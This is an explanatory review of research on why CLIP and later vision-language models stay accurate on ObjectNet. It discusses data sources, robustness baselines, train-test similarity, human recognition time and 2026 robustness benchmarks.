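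To isolate the effect of text, researchers needed images with both captions and class labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. The correct class appeared in this text for 94% of the pictures. They then trained one network on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the class labels. The caption-trained network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, while the label-trained one scored 48.7% and 15.8%.

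These scores should be compared at equal ImageNet accuracy. Label-trained networks given only 30% or 40% of the pictures scored 29.3% and 33.8% on ImageNet, and 6.0% and 7.9% on ObjectNet. A label-trained network at 31.5% on ImageNet would therefore score about 7% on ObjectNet, two points below the caption-trained one. On sketches, the caption-trained network was slightly behind. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network follow roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

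A second experiment removed most of the language from a dataset that does make CLIP more robust. YFCC-15M contains nearly 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same image, and trained it to classify the 11% of pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP, trained on all the pictures and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The classifier's labels came from text, but it became about as robust as CLIP without a language model.

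The remaining possible causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred tests with different prompts, some padded with random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would for a classifier that sometimes guessed at random. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses stayed near the baseline trend. For dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments with subsets, which is weaker evidence because most of those subsets were far smaller than 400 million images.

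They conclude that the source of the images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that text matters mainly because it lets researchers use varied web images without labelling them by hand. Later studies mostly agree, with small differences about text:

- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and an image-only method called DINO on the same 10 million pictures. With linear probes, they scored 53.0% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2. However, probes trained on ImageNet remove much of the advantage in question, and the study did not test ObjectNet.
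- *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared CLIP with ordinary classifiers on mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. CLIP was consistently slightly more robust, perhaps because captions carry more information than labels.
- Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, found that ordinary classifiers with labels taken from captions can be more robust than vision-language models trained on the same data.

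If text has an effect of its own, it appears to be small and to depend on the details of training.

### Which images help, and what mixing does

"More diverse data" is a vague explanation, and Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) made it more precise in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained separate CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two broad collections of web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions). The Reddit pictures gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while Shutterstock's were best for sketches. The Reddit collection came from 350 forums chosen to contain mostly photographs and few pictures of people. That may make it more similar to ObjectNet's amateur pictures of household objects, but the study did not test this.

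Mixing two sources did not beat using the better one alone, as it should have if variety were what mattered. Models trained on 7.5 million Flickr pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs fell on a line between the lines for the two sources alone. Using all 30 million pairs raised accuracy but left the models on the same intermediate line. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's.

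Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a two-class model much like the one that accounts for the baseline trend. Let θ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the corresponding directions in the standard and shifted tests. On the probit scale, accuracies then follow a line whose slope is proportional to (θ₂·θ)/(θ₁·θ). Training on n₁ images from source A and n₂ from source B gives a direction θ that is the weighted average of the two sources' directions, θ_A and θ_B. The slope for the mixture is therefore proportional to

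(n₁ θ₂·θ_A + n₂ θ₂·θ_B) / (n₁ θ₁·θ_A + n₂ θ₁·θ_B),

which always lies between the slopes for A and B when the terms in the denominator are positive. Suppose that A has a slope of 0.6, B has a slope of 0.8, and both contribute equally to the denominator. The mixture then has a slope of 0.7. For models with 80% standard accuracy, this means 72.2% on the shifted test, compared with 69.3% for A and 75.0% for B. Adding A's images to B's makes the model less robust at a given standard accuracy.

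So robustness depends on how well the training images match the particular shift, and a web collection can match the shift in one test but not in another. These experiments used at most 30 million pairs, less than a tenth of CLIP's training set. The researchers expect the pattern to hold at full scale, because small CLIP models and OpenAI's large ones appear to follow the same trend.

### Does CLIP's advantage depend on the baseline?

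Effective robustness uses ImageNet as the familiar test for every model. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) object that this is unfair when only some of the models were trained on ImageNet. Suppose an ImageNet model and a web-trained model are equally accurate on ObjectNet. The web-trained model will probably score lower on ImageNet, whose pictures are less familiar to it. The baseline then predicts a lower ObjectNet score for the web-trained model, so the same ObjectNet score counts as greater robustness. When Shi and colleagues used Flickr pictures as the standard test instead, the result reversed, and ImageNet models appeared more robust than Flickr-trained ones on ImageNetV2.

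Their remedy is to use one familiar test for each training source. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test drawn from the web collection, the new baseline is

logit β(x, y) = a·logit(x) + b·logit(y) + c,

where a, b and c are fitted to many models. This replaces the baseline line with a plane. The table gives the average effective robustness on ObjectNet, in points, under each baseline. Here the baseline is fitted to all the groups together, so ImageNet models need not average zero.

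| Training data | One familiar test | Two familiar tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in the comparison with Flickr | −0.99 | 0.74 |
| Flickr (YFCC) | 3.32 | 1.27 |
| ImageNet, in the comparison with LAION | −1.90 | 1.14 |
| LAION | 4.24 | 1.77 |

The Flickr-trained models' lead over ImageNet models shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.5, and the LAION-trained models' lead shrinks from 6.1 to 0.6. Individual ImageNet models vary by about four points around their average, so the remaining leads mean little. The lead of OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP trained on 400 million LAION pairs, falls from 6.94 points to −1.35. One group of Flickr-trained models, which combined CLIP's method with image-only learning, is an exception and keeps 5.0 points of its 14.8-point lead. The plane also fits ObjectNet less well than it fits most of the other shifts. In the LAION comparison, it accounts for 91% of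 the variation on ObjectNet and 98% on artistic renditions.

The objection undermines the claim that CLIP's training method makes a model lose less accuracy than usual on unfamiliar images. It does not change the raw scores. Zero-shot CLIP still labels 72.3% of ObjectNet's images correctly, which benefits someone who needs to recognize objects in odd positions. The objection is also consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that data matters more than method. If two models differ only in which images are familiar to them, a baseline that accounts for familiarity should remove most of the difference.

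The new measure also cannot be used to judge OpenAI's own model, because it requires a test drawn from each model's training data and OpenAI has not published CLIP's. Shi and colleagues add that ObjectNet may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on so much of the web. If so, such a model could score high because ObjectNet's images are fairly familiar to it, and its small effective robustness could mean that it has no special ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

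## What later scores and harder tests show

Image models released since CLIP have raised the best ObjectNet scores from about 72% to between 80% and 90%. Most of the figures come from two papers. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind model and compares its zero-shot accuracy with that of CLIP and other predecessors. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta model trained on billions of Facebook and Instagram images, and compares linear probes trained on ImageNet.

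### ObjectNet scores since CLIP

CLIP learns from paired images and texts by matching each image to its text within a batch. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 also learn from images and texts, but they classify each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Meta's Perception Encoder learns from images paired with text too, while Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for a large version of each model.

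| Model | Method | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | Zero-shot | 75.5 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP (2023) | Zero-shot | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| DINOv2 (2023) | Linear probe | 87.3 | 66.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Linear probe | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | Linear probe | 88.4 | 79.0 |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | Linear probe | 89.3 | 80.2 |
| Xray-Visual (2026) | Linear probe | 89.3 | 83.8 |

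Scores are comparable only within one method. The zero-shot table in *SigLIP 2* does not list the ObjectNet classes, but its CLIP score is close to the 72.3% that OpenAI reported for a version with larger input images, so both scores probably cover the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The probe scores must also cover these classes, because a probe trained on ImageNet can predict only ImageNet classes.

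SigLIP 2's scores depend heavily on the evaluation method. With a probe, its accuracy is 4.1 points higher on ImageNet but 9.4 points lower on ObjectNet than in the zero-shot test. As with CLIP, part of the difference may come from the class names.

Much of the progress goes beyond what better ImageNet accuracy would predict. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.1 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 12.6. DINOv3 also slightly beats SigLIP 2 when both use a probe, which fits the earlier finding that a model does not need text to become robust.

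Models with the same ImageNet score can now differ widely on ObjectNet. One example is DFN, whose makers selected its training images with a filtering network fine-tuned partly on ImageNet. At the same network size and image resolution, DFN and the first SigLIP both score 76.2% on ImageNet, but DFN scores 63.2% on ObjectNet and SigLIP 70.7%. A larger DFN model scores 82.2% on ImageNet and 74.8% on ObjectNet, while a SigLIP 2 model of similar size scores 82.5% and 83.0%. A filter that favours ImageNet-like pictures might well produce this pattern, though the models also differ in other ways.

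Larger networks also score higher. When Tschannen and colleagues test SigLIP 2 on images of 256 by 256 pixels, ObjectNet accuracy rises from 74.5% with an image network of 86 million parameters to 87.1% with one of a billion. ImageNet accuracy rises less, from 79.1% to 84.5%.

None of these scores is directly comparable with the 95% that people reached on ObjectNet, because people named the objects freely while the models chose from a fixed list. Wrong labels also make it unclear what a perfect model would score. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that chat models that accept images did considerably better on ImageNet once people had corrected its labels. When annotators re-examined difficult images, they often adopted the answer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. ObjectNet also has some wrong labels and near-duplicate classes, so some of the SigLIP 2 answers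 still marked wrong may be correct.

Researchers usually test chat models on image collections other than ObjectNet, but some have turned chat models into systems that produce embeddings, as CLIP does. Mishra and colleagues list scores for several of these systems, with about two billion parameters each, on a benchmark suite that includes ObjectNet. Two versions of one system, VLM2Vec, start from the chat model Qwen2-VL. The first scores 77.5% on ImageNet and 37.1% on ObjectNet, and the second scores 80.8% and 65.2%. The best chat-based system in the list reaches 71.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 79.4% for a Meta model of similar size. These figures come from a different test procedure, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table. They suggest that the later training of a chat model can greatly change its ObjectNet score while barely changing its ImageNet score.

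### Whether the test images had become familiar

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may do well on ObjectNet because some of those images closely resemble the test images. To test this, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed such images from a training set and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest.

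They started with LAION-400M, the collection behind OpenCLIP, and removed duplicates to leave about 200 million images. To compare two images, they used the cosine similarity s of the embeddings that an existing CLIP model gave them. For each test image t, they found its closest match among ImageNet's training images:

m(t) = max s(t, x), over all ImageNet training images x.

They then deleted every web image z for which s(t, z) > m(t) for at least one test image t, so that no test image had a closer match in the web collection than in ImageNet. If CLIP's advantage came from close matches that ImageNet lacked, that advantage should have disappeared.

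For ObjectNet, the rule removed only 266,025 images, about 0.1% of the collection. In the main experiment, the researchers also added ImageNet's training images to the web images, and the removal lowered ObjectNet accuracy from 43.99% to 43.73%. Without the ImageNet images, the removal lowered it from 44.80% to 42.80%. These scores are low because the researchers used a version of CLIP small enough to train many times.

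Even the two-point fall may have little to do with images that resemble ObjectNet's. Removing images similar to ImageNet's test set lowered ObjectNet accuracy by the same amount, to 42.79%. In the experiment with ImageNet added, removing images similar to other test sets raised ObjectNet accuracy, in one case to 45.33%. Differences of a point or two between training runs therefore mean little. Accuracy on a test set of sketches fell by more, 5.4 points, after the rule removed 8.3 million similar images.

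The retrained model also kept its advantage over an ordinary classifier on ObjectNet. It scored 62.3% on ImageNet and 42.8% on ObjectNet without training on any ImageNet images, while a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 77.2% and 36.6%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training images very similar to the test images cannot explain most of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns more general features from a large and varied collection.

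The first half of that conclusion is well supported for ObjectNet. The researchers found no near-duplicates of its shared-class images in LAION-400M, and its photographs were about as close to ImageNet as to LAION before any images were removed. The second half is less certain, because the rule removed only the closest matches. About 1.6 million of the remaining web images were nearly as similar to ObjectNet's photographs as the closest ImageNet images were, compared with 52,000 such images in ImageNet. The retrained CLIP could therefore still learn from many roughly similar pictures.

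Another of their experiments shows that this looser kind of similarity matters. From 200 million web images, they kept the 100 million most similar to six test sets, including ObjectNet. A model trained on these scored 43.6% on ObjectNet, only about a point lower than one trained on all 200 million. A model trained on 100 million images chosen without regard to the test sets scored 39.6%. Testing whether CLIP can recognize an overturned chair without having seen one would require removing every overturned chair from its training data. The team did not attempt this, explaining that nobody can draw a clear boundary around such a category.

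Familiarity also seems to matter for newer models. Mishra and colleagues tested whether models give higher similarity scores to pairs of posts that people had judged similar. On their scale, 50 means guessing and 100 means a perfect ranking. A smaller version of Perception Encoder scored 88.5 when both items were advertisements, but 56.1 when one was an Instagram video. Meta's model, which was trained on Instagram and Facebook posts, scored 90.2 and 67.0 on the same comparisons. It did not lead on CIFAR's tiny pictures, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to a mismatch with its training images. A model can therefore score high on ObjectNet and still do much worse on other kinds of images.

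### Images that people need time to recognize

Some of ObjectNet's creators came to think the test had a different problem because too many of its photographs were easy. In a 2023 study of image difficulty, Mayo and colleagues, including Barbu, measured how long people needed to see an object before they could name it.

The study used 4,771 cropped images, about half from each dataset, in 50 shared classes. Participants saw each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern then replaced it to stop further visual processing, and participants chose a class name without a time limit. The 2,647 online workers made 200,382 judgements, with seven people seeing each image at each duration. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers named the object correctly.

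Easy images account for slightly under 90% of the score in both datasets, so a model could fail on nearly every hard image and still score close to 90%.

The hard images tend to show atypical objects, difficult lighting or partly hidden objects, but the researchers found no simple rule for what makes an image hard. They compared viewing times on ImageNet with another group's labels for 16 properties, such as pose and lighting, and found no correlation. Human difficulty is therefore distinct from the rotations and viewpoints that ObjectNet's creators controlled.

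Most models did much worse on images that people needed longer to recognize. The table gives accuracy in percent for the images people recognized after 17 milliseconds and for those that needed the 10-second display.

| Model | ImageNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 76.1 | 49.0 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8 | 85.5 | 72.7 | 30.7 |
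| CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 95.6 | 88.9 | 48.6 | 33.6 |
| CLIP, large (ViT-L/14) | 98.1 | 97.4 | 72.3 | 70.1 |

Making a ResNet larger helped mainly on easy ObjectNet images. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet shrank from 18 to 8 points on the easiest images but grew from 28 to 42 on the hardest. The gap on the hardest images grew because accuracy rose by 24 points on ImageNet but only 10 on ObjectNet. In most other model families, larger models also did not narrow the gap on hard images.

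CLIP was the exception. The gap on the hardest images fell from 15 points for its small version to about 2 for its large version. Mayo and colleagues call vision-language models the most robust and human-like of the models they tested, and say the reasons for CLIP's unusual pattern "are unknown". They also saw signs that the largest CLIP models were beginning to lose some of this robustness. A higher-resolution version of the large model had a gap of 3.8 points on the hardest images.

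The comparison favours CLIP in one respect, because the researchers fine-tuned the other models, but not CLIP, on ImageNet images of the 50 classes, and such fine-tuning tends to widen the gap. CLIP's raw scores are stronger evidence. It scored 70.1% on the hardest ObjectNet images, while the best other model, a ResNeXt pre-trained on web images, scored 57.4%.

The large CLIP model still missed about 30% of these images, while laboratory participants with 10 seconds to look missed almost none.

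Barbu and his co-authors thus acknowledged that CLIP had broken the old trend, four years after predicting that more data would bring diminishing returns. They credited this to "multimodal learning", meaning training on images and text together. Fang and colleagues' experiments and DINOv3's later success without text are evidence against that explanation. Barbu and his co-authors also recommended that researchers measure viewing times while collecting a dataset, at a cost of a few hundred dollars, so that they can include more hard images.

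### Rotation and background in tests from 2026

Large image models now recognize most household objects that people can identify at a glance, even in ObjectNet's unusual positions. In the 2026 tests, models made mistakes under other conditions, such as when pictures were turned upside down or objects had little to do with the rest of the scene.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They edited images in 49 ways, many of them at three strengths, and asked the same multiple-choice questions before and after. The main comparison covers nine of the models. With the original images, these models correctly answered 85 to 91% of 869 questions from MMBench, a test of visual understanding. Turning the images upside down lowered their accuracy by 10.3 points on average, mirroring them from left to right lowered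 it by 6.9, and making them much darker lowered it by only 1.6.

Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without any image, which lowered accuracy by 46.7 points. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by about 22% as much. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from edits that resample or distort the image. The researchers suggest that such edits disturb the small patches into which these models divide an image.

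Turning a picture upside down is a cruder test than ObjectNet's rotations because it inverts the room along with the chair, and such pictures are presumably rarer on the web than pictures of overturned chairs in upright rooms. The test also kept the original answer key after each edit. If a question asks what is on the left, mirroring the picture makes the old answer wrong, and a model that answers correctly for the mirrored picture loses the point. Some of the lost points therefore probably don't reflect failures of recognition. The results also may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

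*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem closest to ObjectNet's. It collects objects that have little connection with the main subject of a photograph or that appear in an untypical form. The researchers found them by using several models that match images with text, as CLIP does, to look for objects whose names matched the picture poorly. Objects became hard cases if the models agreed they were unusual, and easier cases if the models disagreed. People then checked the selection. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard.

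Ten leading vision-language models, both open and commercial, did notably worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, even when the objects belonged to common categories. But Lin and colleagues chose images that models found difficult, much as the makers of ImageNet-A did, so the size of the drop partly reflects that selection. The result complements Mohammad and Younis's by suggesting that surroundings can lead models to miss an object as well as to report an absent one.

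Written words can also mislead models. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong word attached, such as a printed or handwritten label. They also used ImageNet-A and computer-generated pictures of animals in odd situations, optimized to fool a classifier. SigLIP 2 did best overall. CLIP models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes scored 31.6% on the mislabelled objects and 34.2% on ImageNet-A, both lower than ordinary CLIP.
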